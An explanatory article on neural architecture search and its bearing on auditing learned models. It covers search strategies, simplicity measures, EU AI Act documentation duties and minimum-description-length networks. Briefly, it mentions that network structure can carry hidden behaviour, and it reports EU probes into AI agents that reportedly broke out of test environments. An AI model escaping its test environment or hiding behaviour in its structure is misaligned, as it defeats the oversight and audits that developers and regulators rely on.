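# Neural architecture search and its implications for auditing large learned models

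## Architecture search and model auditing: the basic ideas

Neural architecture search is the automated choice of a neural network's structure. A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple arithmetic, and its structure is the number of layers, how wide they are and how they connect. Engineers long chose these by hand, through trial and error and by copying designs that had worked. In an architecture search, a program proposes candidate structures, scores them and uses the scores to propose more.

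Architecture search matters to people who audit models they did not build. A regulator or outside researcher examining a large model wants to know how it computes its answers and whether the developer's account of how it was made is accurate. When a program chose the model's structure, the engineers may have no reason to offer for it beyond its score. Whether that makes the model harder to understand depends on what the score measured.

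### Architecture and weights

A small network can identify which of three species an iris belongs to from four measurements of its petals and sepals. It has four inputs, one hidden layer of five units, and three outputs, one for each species. Each hidden unit multiplies each measurement by a separate weight, then adds the products and a constant. If the sum is positive, the unit passes it on; otherwise, it passes on zero. Each output combines the five hidden values in the same way, but without the cut-off at zero. The network chooses the species with the highest output.

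Everything in that description belongs to the architecture. The weights are the numbers that training fills in. There are 43 of them, counting the constants, with 25 for the hidden layer and 18 for the outputs. Training starts from random values and adjusts them step by step to reduce the errors on known examples. The starting values depend on the seed, a number that fixes the random choices of a run, so two runs of the same architecture with different seeds usually end with different weights. An examiner learns little from comparing these weights one by one, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves every output unchanged, and five units can be ordered in 120 ways.

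Depth is the number of layers that a signal passes through in sequence. A second hidden layer of five units would make the iris network deeper and raise its weights from 43 to 73. Width is the number of units in a layer, and widening the single hidden layer from five units to ten would give 83 weights. Connectivity is the pattern of what feeds what. A skip connection, which bypasses a layer, could run from the four measurements straight to the three outputs and would add 12 weights. (In very deep networks a skip connection usually adds an earlier layer's values to a later layer's unchanged, and costs no weights.)

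Large language models also have depth, width and connectivity, and they have billions of weights. Most of them are transformers. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between the words of a text, and layers much like those described above.

### The three parts of a search

Every architecture search has a search space, a search strategy and a way of scoring candidates.

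The search space is the set of architectures the search can propose. Suppose a designer fixes the number of layers at ten and lets the search choose one of three widths for each layer and whether to give it a skip connection. Each layer then has six options, and the whole network has 6^10, or 60,466,176, possible structures. At one hour of training each on a single processor, trying them all would take about 6,900 years. A fourth width would raise the number to 1.07 billion. If the designer kept three widths but replaced the skip-connection choice with optional links from any layer to any later one, there would be 45 possible links and roughly two billion billion structures, of which any search covers only a tiny fraction.

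The program can never select an architecture that the designer left out of the search space, however good it might be, so part of what looks like a discovery by the program is a decision the designer made beforehand.

The search strategy determines which candidates to try next. The simplest strategy picks them at random. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates. In the ten-layer example, it might start by training and scoring fifty random structures. It then creates a new structure, either by copying one of the better ones and changing the copy, say by widening the seventh layer, or by joining the first four layers of one structure to the last six of another. It trains and scores the new structure, drops the worst member of the population, and creates another. Other strategies train a second network to propose candidates, or fit a statistical model that predicts scores and use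 its predictions to pick the next candidate. Still others combine all the options in one large network and use the ordinary training procedure to adjust how much each one contributes.

The search ranks candidates by a score called fitness. Researchers can measure fitness by training each candidate fully and testing its accuracy on held-out data, but doing this for thousands of candidates takes a lot of computation. They therefore train candidates briefly, predict their scores from their design, or use weight sharing, which scores many candidates with one common set of trained weights. With each of these shortcuts, the search optimises a proxy for the accuracy a candidate would reach after full training.

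Selecting the candidate with the highest measured accuracy also introduces error, because the top score is partly luck. If a thousand candidates are equally good, and their measured accuracies vary by chance with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the winner will on average score about 1.6 points too high. A developer who reports that score without testing the winner on data the search never used will therefore tend to overstate its accuracy.

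Architecture search is older than modern deep learning. In 1989 Miller, Todd and Hegde wrote a network's connections as a string that a genetic algorithm could copy and alter. Stanley and Miikkulainen's NEAT (2002) evolved connections and weights together, and protected new structures from competition until they had time to improve. Zoph and Le (2016) trained a controller network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the accuracy of the networks it proposed. They reached an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, which was slightly better than a comparable design made by hand. Real and colleagues (2019) used regularized evolution, a genetic algorithm that drops the oldest candidate rather than the worst. In their comparison, evolution and reinforcement learning performed about equally, and both were only slightly better than random search.

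### What counts as simple

A fitness function can reward simplicity as well as accuracy. But different measures of simplicity rank networks differently, so a network that is simpler by one measure isn't necessarily easier to understand.

Parameter count is the number of weights. Arithmetic operations are the multiplications and additions needed for one answer, and they determine speed and energy use. Description length is the number of bits needed to write the network down, and a search can use it directly as an objective. The number of nonzero connections excludes weights that training or pruning has set to zero. Circuit size is measured separately for each behaviour, because a circuit is a small part of a network that suffices to carry out one behaviour.

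Two hypothetical networks sort greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes. Network A slides sixteen filters of nine weights each over all 1,024 positions in the image, averages each filter's results, and combines the sixteen averages into ten class scores. Network B connects every pixel directly to every class score, but only 50 of the weights behind each score are nonzero, and each of those is either plus one or minus one. The figures below leave out the constants and the few bits that describe the layout.

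| Measure | Network A | Network B | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 304 | 10,240 | A |
| Multiplications per image | 147,616 | 10,240 | B |
| Nonzero weights | 304 | 500 | A |
| Description length in bits | 9,728 | 5,500 | B |
| Nonzero weights behind one class score | 160 | 50 | B |

The description lengths are calculated using 32 bits for each weight of network A and 11 bits for each nonzero weight of network B, with ten to identify the pixel and one for the sign. The last row is an upper limit on circuit size, since a smaller part of either network might be enough to perform the task.

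A search that penalised parameters would choose A, and one that penalised bits would choose B. Neither penalty measures whether a person could understand the network. Network A's filters might be edge detectors that a specialist recognises at once, while B's 50 pixels for a class might look like scattered dots. The claim that a search favoured simple networks is therefore incomplete unless the developer says how simplicity was measured.

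### Several objectives at once

A search with two objectives usually has no single winner. Suppose it ends with four candidates:

- 95% accuracy with 10 million parameters
- 94% accuracy with 4 million
- 93% accuracy with 6 million
- 90% accuracy with 1 million

The 94% network dominates the 93% network because it is both more accurate and smaller, so nobody who cares only about accuracy and size has a reason to choose the 93% network. Among the other three, each more accurate network is also larger. These three make up the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

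To choose a network from the front, a developer must decide how much accuracy to give up to save a million parameters. If the developer subtracts a tenth of a point of accuracy for every million parameters, the 95% network scores highest. At half a point the 94% network does, and at two points the 90% network does. This penalty is a single number in a configuration file, and anyone who wants to know why a developer shipped one model and dropped another needs to see it.

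Whether one network dominates another depends on the list of objectives. Suppose the 93% network had a regular layout that an examiner could analyze in a day, while the 94% network's layout was irregular and hard to follow. If ease of inspection were a third objective, the 93% network would return to the front. A search that measures only accuracy and size discards it, and the developer may never learn that the option existed.

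### Interpretability

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can work out from a model's internals how it computes its outputs. The word is also used more loosely. In *Shaking up the dogma*, a philosophical paper on trade-offs in machine learning, Grote and Buchholz adopt Lipton's 2018 distinction between transparency, which gives insight into a model's mechanism, and post-hoc interpretability, which gives reasons for a prediction after the model has made it. A post-hoc account can be useful without explaining the mechanism, so an examiner who wants to rule out some behaviour needs transparency.

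Even transparency has no single measure. Grote and Buchholz cite Rudin's 2019 definition, under which an interpretable model's form is constrained to make it useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the structure of the subject. They also cite Räz's work on two families of model. A person can grasp the formula of a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, is interpretable because it divides the possible inputs into regions in a simple way. In both families the helpful simplicity is in the model's form, which none of the five counts in the table above measures directly.

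Grote and Buchholz argue that a model need not lose accuracy to be interpretable, although many practitioners believe it does. They say a genuine trade-off requires two aims that cannot both be met, and a hard choice in which each option is better in some relevant respect. They argue that once a model's domain and purpose are well specified, either some model meets both aims or one option is clearly preferable on grounds of knowledge alone. Their examples include medical imaging and scientific discovery, where a developer can state the purpose. The argument applies less well to general-purpose language models, because people use them for tasks their developers did not specify in advance.

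### Kinds of audit

An audit is an independent check of a model's behaviour, its internals or the records of how the developer made it.

A behavioural audit feeds the model inputs and examines the outputs. It needs the least access and works the same way for any architecture, but it can test only a small share of possible inputs. If a model passes all of 10,000 randomly drawn tests, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. For a service that answers ten million requests a day, that could still mean up to 3,000 failures daily. The bound also holds only for requests that resemble the tests.

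An audit of internals examines a model's architecture, its weights and the values its layers compute as it runs. In principle, it can find a mechanism that no test triggered. But it depends on tools that researchers build around familiar structures, so those tools may not suit an unusual structure produced by a search.

An audit of records covers the code, data, logs and decisions. After an architecture search, the relevant records include the search space, the fitness function, the seeds and the candidates that lost. An auditor can use these to learn things they could not learn from the finished model, such as whether the developer passed over a more transparent candidate of nearly equal accuracy. The weakness of such an audit is that the developer writes the records.

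Researchers have shown that a network's structure can itself carry hidden behaviour, so checking the weights and outputs alone is not enough.

### Senses of reproducibility

Records are more useful when an outsider can repeat what they describe. "Reproducible" has at least three meanings in this field, and a search can be reproducible in one sense but not another.

The strictest form of reproducibility requires the same code and the same seed to give the same model. This lets an auditor confirm that the recorded procedure produced the model being audited. It is hard to achieve because computers round the results of their sums, so the order of addition can change the total. In standard arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives a result that differs in the sixteenth decimal place from adding 0.2 and 0.3 first. Processors that work in parallel may add in a different order each time,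 and the differences can grow over millions of training steps.

In a second sense, a result is reproducible if the candidates keep their ranking when they are retrained. Suppose candidate A scores 94.3% and candidate B 94.1%, but after retraining from new seeds A scores 94.0% and B 94.4%. Anyone with the original seeds may be able to reproduce the first result exactly, but the ranking has reversed, so the claim that A is the better architecture no longer holds up. Stable rankings matter more than identical files to someone who wants to know whether the search found anything.

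The third is whether a new search from scratch arrives at a similar architecture. If ten searches keep producing narrow early layers and wide late ones, the task probably favours that shape. But if they produce ten unrelated structures of equal accuracy, the details of any one are largely accidental, and the odd connections an auditor tries to explain may have no purpose. Researchers have to choose how similar two architectures must be to count as the same finding, and they should state that choice before they run the second search.

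### What EU law makes developers record

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which can serve many tasks, to document how they made them. The main duty, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53* (version of 27 July 2026), is to keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results. Developers must supply this on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. Annex XI to the Act sets the minimum content. Developers must also give a separate, shorter set of information to downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model. Annex XII sets the minimum content for this set, which includes the model's architecture and number of parameters.

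In practice developers can work from a template. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a voluntary code, published on 10 July 2025, that developers may follow to show compliance. The transparency chapter of the code, which the European Commission (2025) issued, deals with the first section of Annex XI and with Annex XII, and the *Model Documentation Form* that accompanies it turns those duties into fields to fill in. The fields that bear on structure are these:

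| Field | Detail expected | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | General description, about 20 words | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers |
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | AI Office |
| Size range | One of eight bands, from 1–500 million to over 1 trillion | National authorities, downstream providers |
| Design specifications | Key features with rationale and assumptions, about 100 words | AI Office, national authorities |
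| Training process | Main stages, design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for, about 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Decision rationale | How and why the developer made key choices in training, about 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Model dependencies | Any earlier general-purpose models that the developer modified to make this one | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers |

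The form gives "a transformer architecture" as an example of an architecture entry, a phrase that fits most large language models and omits depth, width and connectivity. No field covers the history of an architecture search, so a developer who used one need not report the search space, the fitness measure, the number of candidates or the reasons for rejecting any of them, though some of this could go into the rationale fields. The form has a line for the computation used in training but none for the computation used on rejected candidates. The field for model dependencies comes closest to recording how a model was derived, since it would at least show that a developer had made the model by altering an earlier one.

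Access to the documentation is also limited. Downstream providers automatically receive the documentation meant for them, but authorities must request theirs through the AI Office, state a legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what their task strictly requires. Confidentiality rules and trade-secret protection cover what they obtain. Under Article 53, the public gets a summary of the training content but none of the structural documentation. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use, are exempt from both documentation duties unless the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk.

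The form applies only to developers that have signed the code. The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that have not signed must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. Article 53 lets the Commission amend the annexes as the technology develops, without a new statute, and this would be the straightforward way to require developers to record searches.

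The Commission's powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. On that description, neither set dealt with how a developer had chosen an architecture.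 If the answers to such requests are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself.

By December 2026 the European Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had broken out of test environments, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

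## A genetic algorithm that rewards short descriptions

A genetic algorithm that rewards short descriptions has produced networks small enough for a person to prove correct. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Lan, Geyer, Chemla and Katzir evolved recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry values forward from step to step. The algorithm favored networks with the lowest total of two lengths, both measured in bits: the length of the network's description and the length of the training data when encoded using the network.

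Most of the tasks were formal languages, sets of strings that follow an exact rule. The simplest, a^n b^n, contains every string made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. At each step the network gives a probability for every possible next symbol, including a marker for the end of the string. Until the first b appears, the next symbol is uncertain. After that, the rest of the string is determined, but the network can predict where it ends only if it has counted the a's.

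### The objective

The search minimises |G| + |D:G|, where G is the network and D is the training data. The term |G| is the number of bits needed to write down the network's architecture and weights, and |D:G| is the number needed to write down the data using the network's predictions. A symbol to which the network gave probability p takes −log2 p bits, so a probability of one half takes one bit, one eighth takes three, and certainty takes none. Rissanen proposed this principle, minimum description length, in 1978. It is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data, which no algorithm can calculate in general.

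The two terms favour different networks on a^n b^n. The researchers drew their training strings with a 0.3 chance of stopping after each a. After each a, a perfect network therefore assigns a probability of 0.7 to another a and 0.3 to the first b, and it needs about 294 bits on average to encode a hundred strings. A network whose outputs are all zero is treated as assigning one third to each of the three symbols, and it needs about 1,215 bits for the same strings. If the search minimised |G| alone, a nearly empty network like this would win, because hardly anything is shorter. When the search minimises the sum, a network that counts scores better as long as its description is less than about 920 bits longer than the nearly empty network's.

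Minimising |D:G| alone leads to overfitting. Suppose 34 of the hundred strings happened to stop after one a, when the expected number was 30. A network that used 0.34 for that step instead of the true 0.3 would shorten |D:G| by about half a bit. Without a penalty for complexity, the search would favour networks that fit this and every other accident of the sample. Minimising the sum rules out this change, because one extra connection adds ten bits or more to the network's description.

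Because both terms are in bits, the developer doesn't have to set a penalty, and the search produces a single winner, whereas genetic algorithms with two objectives produce a Pareto front. The developer still chooses how to encode a network in bits.

### Writing a network as a string of bits

The code for a whole number is a one for each of its binary digits, then a zero, then the binary form itself. So 1 becomes 101, 2 becomes 11010, 3 becomes 11011 and 5 becomes 1110101. The leading ones give the length of the binary form, so a reader can tell where the code ends without a separator. A number with k binary digits takes 2k + 1 bits.

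Each weight is a fraction, written as one bit for the sign followed by the codes for the numerator and denominator. The weight +2/5 is written as 1, 11010, 1110101, which is 13 bits. One half takes 9 bits, but 0.517, or 517/1000, takes 43. Round numbers therefore have shorter codes, whether or not they are small.

Activation functions, which units apply to their sums, also add to the length of a network's description. Leaving the sum unchanged adds nothing, and squaring it adds 2 bits. The cut-off at zero from the iris network, rounding down, and the sigmoid (a smooth curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1) each add 4 bits. A step function, which outputs only 0 or 1, adds 8. The researchers chose these values to match an intuitive idea of simplicity.

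They illustrated the code with a network of three units. Units 1 and 2 are inputs, and unit 3 is the output. Unit 1 feeds unit 3 with a weight of 0.5. Unit 2 feeds it with a weight of 2 through a recurrent connection, which delivers the value from the previous step. Unit 3 adds a bias of 1 and applies a sigmoid. The string lists the number of units and then each unit in order. Each connection appears under the unit it leaves, so its entry needs to name only the unit it enters.

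| Field | Bits | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units: 3 | 11011 | 5 |
| Unit 1: no activation function | 00 | 2 |
| One outgoing connection | 101 | 3 |
| To unit 3 | 11 | 2 |
| Weight +1/2 | 1 101 11010 | 9 |
| Forward | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 2: no activation function | 00 | 2 |
| One outgoing connection | 101 | 3 |
| To unit 3 | 11 | 2 |
| Weight +2/1 | 1 11010 101 | 9 |
| Recurrent | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 3: sigmoid | 01 | 2 |
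| No outgoing connections | 0 | 1 |
| Charge for the sigmoid | 1111 | 4 |
| Bias +1/1 | 1 101 101 | 7 |
| Total | | 53 |

Lan, Geyer and colleagues abbreviated the longer fields in their figure. The table shows these fields in full, based on the written rules. It uses two bits for each unit number, the fewest that can distinguish three units, so 53 is a minimum.

### Tournaments, mutations and islands

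The genetic algorithm starts from networks with no hidden units. It picks their activation functions, connections and weights at random, but gives every output at least one connection from an input. All further structure has to come from mutation.

At each step the program draws two networks at random and compares their totals. It copies the one with the lower total, changes the copy once, scores it and puts it in the place of the loser. This is tournament selection. A mutation can do any of the following:

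- add or remove a unit
- add or remove a forward or recurrent connection
- add or remove a bias
- change the numerator, denominator or sign of a weight or bias
- change an activation function

Some mutations create a loop among the forward connections, which would leave no order for computing the network's values. The program ignores the connection that closes the loop but still counts it in the description length, so selection eventually removes it unless further mutations make it useful.

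A large population can settle too early on one mediocre design, so the researchers divided theirs into 250 islands of 500 networks and ran separate tournaments on each island. The islands exchanged two networks every 1,000 generations or every 30 minutes, whichever came sooner. A generation was 500 tournaments on each island, and a run lasted 25,000 generations, so the researchers scored about 3.1 billion networks per run. They ran each task three times with different seeds.

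The weights evolve along with the structure, so the search needs no separate training step and none of the shortcuts that most architecture searches use to estimate a candidate's accuracy. The fitness is the exact objective, computed on the full training set. The researchers published their code, so an outsider can repeat the search, but the 30-minute rule complicates an exact repeat. A faster machine may exchange networks at different generations and end up with a different winner from the same seed.

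### Results on formal languages

For comparison, the researchers trained standard recurrent networks in 84 configurations, three times each. The configurations combined three designs (Elman networks, gated recurrent units, and long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs), four sizes, and seven settings for regularization, a penalty that discourages large weights. For the counting languages in the first four rows below, the small training set had 100 strings and the large one had 500. The researchers tested each network on strings longer than any in its training set. With 100 strings of a^n b^n, the longest training string had 14 a's, and the test strings had from 15 to 1,015.

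| Task | Evolved, small set | Evolved, large set | Best standard, small set | Best standard, large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| a^n b^n c^n | 96.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| a^n b^n c^n d^n | 68.6% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| a^n b^2n | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Dyck-1 | 69.9% | 100% | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Addition | 100% | 100% | 74.9% | 79.4% |

For the first four languages, accuracy is the share of predictable steps at which the network gives the right symbol the highest probability. The standard networks appear nearly perfect, but a network could get these scores without counting. Suppose a network first predicts an a, then always predicts the letter it has just read. On a^n b^n, it would get every predictable step right except the end of the string. The average test string has 516 predictable steps, so the network's accuracy would be 99.8%.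 The same trick would score 99.8% on the three-letter and four-letter languages, and 99.9% on a^n b^2n. The standard networks may not have used this trick, but their accuracy is no evidence that they could count.

With 100 strings of a^n b^n c^n, the evolved network scored below the trick, but it assigned better probabilities than the best standard network, averaging 0.49 bits per symbol against 0.63. A perfect network would average 0.17.

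Dyck-1 is the language of correctly balanced brackets. No step in it is fully predictable, so the researchers counted the steps at which a network gave every illegal symbol a probability below 0.005. After training on 100 strings, the evolved network did this at 69.9% of steps, and its probabilities were worse overall than those of the best standard network. After training on 500 strings, it reached 100%. On Dyck-2, which has two kinds of bracket, the best evolved network reached 99.3% after training on 20,000 strings, compared with 89.0% for the best standard network.

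Lan, Geyer and colleagues attributed the failures on the counting languages to the search rather than the objective. They had good evidence for a^n b^n c^n, because the perfect network that evolved from 500 strings would also have had a lower total on the set of 100 than the network the genetic algorithm found there. For a^n b^n c^n d^n, they had no perfect network to compare. They argued that a fourth letter needs more input and output units, which multiplies the possible mutations at each step, and they assumed that a bigger population or more generations would be enough.

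The table gives accuracies for the networks that did best on the test data. Choosing them this way favours every method, but it most helps those with many runs, and the standard networks had 252 runs per training set while the evolved ones had three. When the researchers chose by score on the training data instead, a different evolved network was selected on three of seven tasks with the small sets and two with the large ones. Only one of those changes lowered a perfect score, from 100% to 97.6% on a^n b^n c^n with 500 strings. The evolved networks chosen this way still beat the standard ones on every task. The researchers accepted that their objective was "not immune to overfitting" when the sample was unlucky.

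### How the a^n b^n network counts

The network that evolved for a^n b^n has one hidden unit, whose value feeds back into it at the next step. The unit's bias subtracts 1 at every symbol, and the input adds 2 if the symbol is an a, so the value rises by 1 for each a and falls by 1 for each b. On aaabbb, it rises to 1, 2 and 3 above its level at the start of the string, then falls to 2, 1 and 0 above it.

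The proof follows from this. For any n, after n a's and k b's, the unit's count is n − k above its starting level, so it first returns to that level when k equals n. During the b's, the output units give b nearly all the probability while the count is above its starting level, then give nearly all of it to the end marker when the count returns there. During the a's, the count doesn't affect the prediction, and the outputs for a and b only have to stay in the ratio 7 to 3. A reader can check each phase by hand.

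Lan, Geyer and colleagues proved that the network gives the correct probability, to within one in a million, for every symbol in every a^n b^n string. The error comes from a sigmoid, whose output can approach zero but never reach it. They also proved results for five other tasks: a^n b^n c^n, a^n b^2n, a^n b^m c^(n+m), Dyck-1 and addition. They gave no theorem for a^n b^n c^n d^n or Dyck-2, the tasks on which no evolved network was perfect.

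### Why a proof is a stronger audit than a test set

The proof covers every length of a^n b^n, while the test set stops at 1,015 a's. Three of the four researchers, Lan, Chemla and Katzir, later showed in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) that a test can miss errors on longer strings. They trained small LSTMs on a^n b^n by gradient descent, the standard training method. They tried 3,360 combinations of settings and seeds and kept the network that scored best on a validation set containing every length from 22 to 71.

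That network handled every string correctly up to n = 72. From n = 73, it accepted strings with one b too few. Its internal count leaked slightly at each step, and by then the leak was large enough to shift where the network placed the end of the string. An auditor who tested every length up to 72 would have found nothing wrong. Random tests drawn from the training distribution would have done no better, since only about one string in 200 billion is long enough to expose the fault.

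A proof rules out such a fault because it applies to the mechanism. Anyone with the weights can check the proof, even if the search can't be repeated or the developer's logs are false.

Still, it depends on two things outside the network. One is an exact statement of correct behaviour, which a^n b^n has but most uses of a language model lack. The other is exact arithmetic, because the theorem assumes the count can grow to any size without rounding. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a counter that goes up by one stops increasing at 16,777,216, so the network would fail on strings with more a's than that. An auditor would need to add a limit on string length or check the software separately.

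### Comparison with ordinary regularization

Most developers who want simple weights use L1 or L2 regularization. L1 adds up the sizes of the weights, L2 adds up their squares, and training minimises this sum as a penalty along with the prediction error. Both methods treat a small number as a simple one. The number 0.0382917 is small, but its digits can carry a lot of information about accidents in the training data.

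To find out whether this matters, Lan and colleagues built a perfect a^n b^n network by hand, using an LSTM with three memory cells. Two cells hold the constant 1, and the third holds the number of a's minus the number of b's. An LSTM has gates that control how much of each value it keeps, and a partly open gate makes the count leak. They held the gates fully open with weights of 127. They then scored this network and the best trained one under several objectives, with these results (lower is better):

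| Objective | Hand-built network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With L1, penalty strength 0.1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| With L2, penalty strength 0.1 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Prediction error alone can't separate the perfect network from the flawed one. Another trained network, which none of the usual safeguards stopped, scored 0.357, slightly better than the perfect network, because it fitted the sample more closely than the true rule does. L1 and L2 both favour the flawed network by a wide margin because the perfect one needs large weights. Only description length ranks the perfect network first. The two fit the data about equally well, so almost all of the difference in description length comes from their weights, which are round numbers in the perfect network and long fractions in the flawed one.

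The researchers also scored a grid of slightly altered copies of the hand-built network. With L1 or L2, an altered copy scored best, though it was less accurate on the test strings. With description length, the hand-built network itself scored best. This second result is weaker than it looks, because randomly altering round weights turns them into long fractions, so almost any network with round weights would score best among its neighbours, whether or not it was correct. The hand-built network also had an advantage in the comparison above, since its designers chose 127 over 128 to save bits. Lan and colleagues acknowledged that they had examined only a small part of the possible weights, and that a flawed network with a shorter description could exist elsewhere.

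In 2025 the same group widened the comparison to include grammars that need more than counting, both structure search and training with a fixed structure, and both gradient descent and genetic search. Only minimizing description length consistently kept perfect networks perfect or made them shorter. L1 regularization, L2 regularization and training without regularization all pushed networks away from perfect solutions. The range of tests makes this result hard to attribute to one convenient hand-built example.

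L1 and L2 give gradient descent a smooth slope to follow. Description length jumps when a weight moves from 1/2 to 0.517, and a small step gives little indication of which way to go. The lack of a smooth slope is why the 2021 search used a genetic algorithm, and it is the main obstacle to using the objective on larger models.

### Scale and the choice of code

The networks with proofs have only a handful of units, and they learned languages with two or three letters, brackets, or sums. The search scored billions of candidates to find each one. A line of descent collects roughly one mutation per generation, so 25,000 generations could not set the weights of a modest image classifier one at a time, let alone those of a large language model. The failure on a^n b^n c^n d^n shows that adding a single letter can make the method fail.

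The result also depends on the encoding scheme. If every weight took 32 bits, one half and 0.517 would have equally long descriptions, so the search would not favour round numbers. It would still favour fewer connections, but the remaining weights would be harder to reason about. If the step function took fewer bits to encode, the search might build counters out of switches. An auditor therefore needs to see the encoding scheme, just as they need to see the penalty setting in a search with two objectives.

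Abudy, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Description Length Hopfield Networks*, found the same dependence in a different kind of network. A Hopfield network stores patterns and, when given a damaged one, retrieves the closest match. They trained theirs on noisy images of digits and chose how many patterns to store by minimising description length. This usually recovered the right number, and the stored patterns resembled clean digits. Two ways of encoding the pixels gave similar results, so not every choice of code matters. But with only one training image, neither encoding favoured anything over memorising it, and the researchers noted that a code with richer building blocks could change that. They also replaced the genetic algorithm with simulated annealing, which alters one candidate at a time and accepts some harmful changes early on, so the objective doesn't require an evolutionary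 search.

In theory, Kolmogorov complexity reduces the dependence on the code, because its description lengths exceed those of any computable measure by at most a constant that doesn't grow with the data. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) develops description-length objectives for transformers that approach this ideal in the limit, and it describes a remaining gap between such theory and the objectives that developers can use in practice. The choice of code also still matters for networks as small as the evolved ones, because the constant can be large compared with a network of a few dozen bits. Developers who want large models with readable internals can use a cruder measure, the number of nonzero connections, which ignores how many bits each weight takes.

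## Searching for accurate image classifiers with separable representations

A search can also optimize for interpretability alongside accuracy. *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS* (Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs, 2021; revised 2023) does this for image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Its method, XNAS, searches for networks that classify accurately and whose internal values differ clearly from class to class, a property called introspectability. The search returns a Pareto front of networks rather than a single best one.

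### The search space

XNAS uses the search space from *NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020). Every network in this space begins with a layer of 16 filters, followed by three stages of five cells each. The stages have 16, 32 and 64 channels (parallel grids of values), and a fixed block between stages halves the height and width of the grids. All fifteen cells in a network have the same internal structure, which is the only thing the search chooses.

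A cell has four nodes. An edge runs from each node to every later one, which makes six edges, and each node adds up what arrives. Each edge carries one of five operations:

- a 3×3 convolution, which slides filters over the grids and combines each value with its neighbours
- a 1×1 convolution, which combines the channels at each position separately
- 3×3 average pooling, which replaces each value with the average of its neighbourhood and has no weights
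- a skip connection, which passes the values on unchanged
- "zeroize", which removes the edge

Five options on six edges give 5^6, or 15,625, encodings, but many of them describe the same network. For example, if the edge from the first node to the second is removed, the second node receives no input, so all 25 ways of filling its two outgoing edges give the same structure. Counting such duplicates once leaves 6,466 distinct structures.

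The space is small enough that Dong and Yang trained every network in it on three image datasets. They published the training logs and trained weights, so an outsider can compare the network a search selects with every other network in the space. But keeping the space small limits its variety. The widths are fixed and nearly all the computation is convolution or averaging, so XNAS could never find a network that was easier to understand because it worked differently.

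### How NSGA-II chooses the survivors

XNAS uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for several objectives that Deb and colleagues published in 2002. It creates as many new networks as it already has, pools the old and the new, and keeps the better half. Suppose the pool holds these eight hypothetical networks and four can survive:

| Network | Accuracy | Introspectability | Front | Crowding distance |
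|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 0.10 | 1 | End of front |
| B | 86% | 0.20 | 1 | 0.41 |
| C | 85% | 0.22 | 1 | 0.59 |
| D | 80% | 0.35 | 1 | 1.59 |
| E | 60% | 0.50 | 1 | End of front |
| F | 84% | 0.15 | 2 | Not needed |
| G | 78% | 0.30 | 2 | Not needed |
| H | 70% | 0.12 | 3 | Not needed |

The program first finds the networks that no other network dominates, which form front 1. It sets them aside and finds the undominated networks among the rest, which form front 2. It repeats this until every network has a rank, then fills the available places one front at a time, starting with front 1.

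Front 1 has five networks for four places, so the program uses a second criterion, crowding distance, to choose among them. For each network and each objective, it measures the gap between the neighbours on either side as a share of the front's range, then adds up the shares. Network B lies between A and C, which differ in accuracy by 3 points out of 28, or 0.11, and in introspectability by 0.12 out of 0.40, or 0.30, so B's crowding distance is 0.41. The program always keeps the networks at the two ends. It drops B, which has the smallest distance, although no network beats B on both objectives. This rule keeps the survivors spread along the front, and it is why a network like E survives with an accuracy of only 60%.

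The program then picks parents by tournament. It draws two survivors and takes the one from the better front or, if both are in the same front, the one with the larger crowding distance. It makes new networks by mutation and by crossover, which combines two parents.

*NSGA-Net* (Lu, Whalen and colleagues, 2018) had already applied NSGA-II to architecture search, with classification error and the number of arithmetic operations as the objectives. It represented each network's connections as a string of bits. A child kept the bits its parents shared and took the rest at random from either parent, and a mutation flipped at most one bit.

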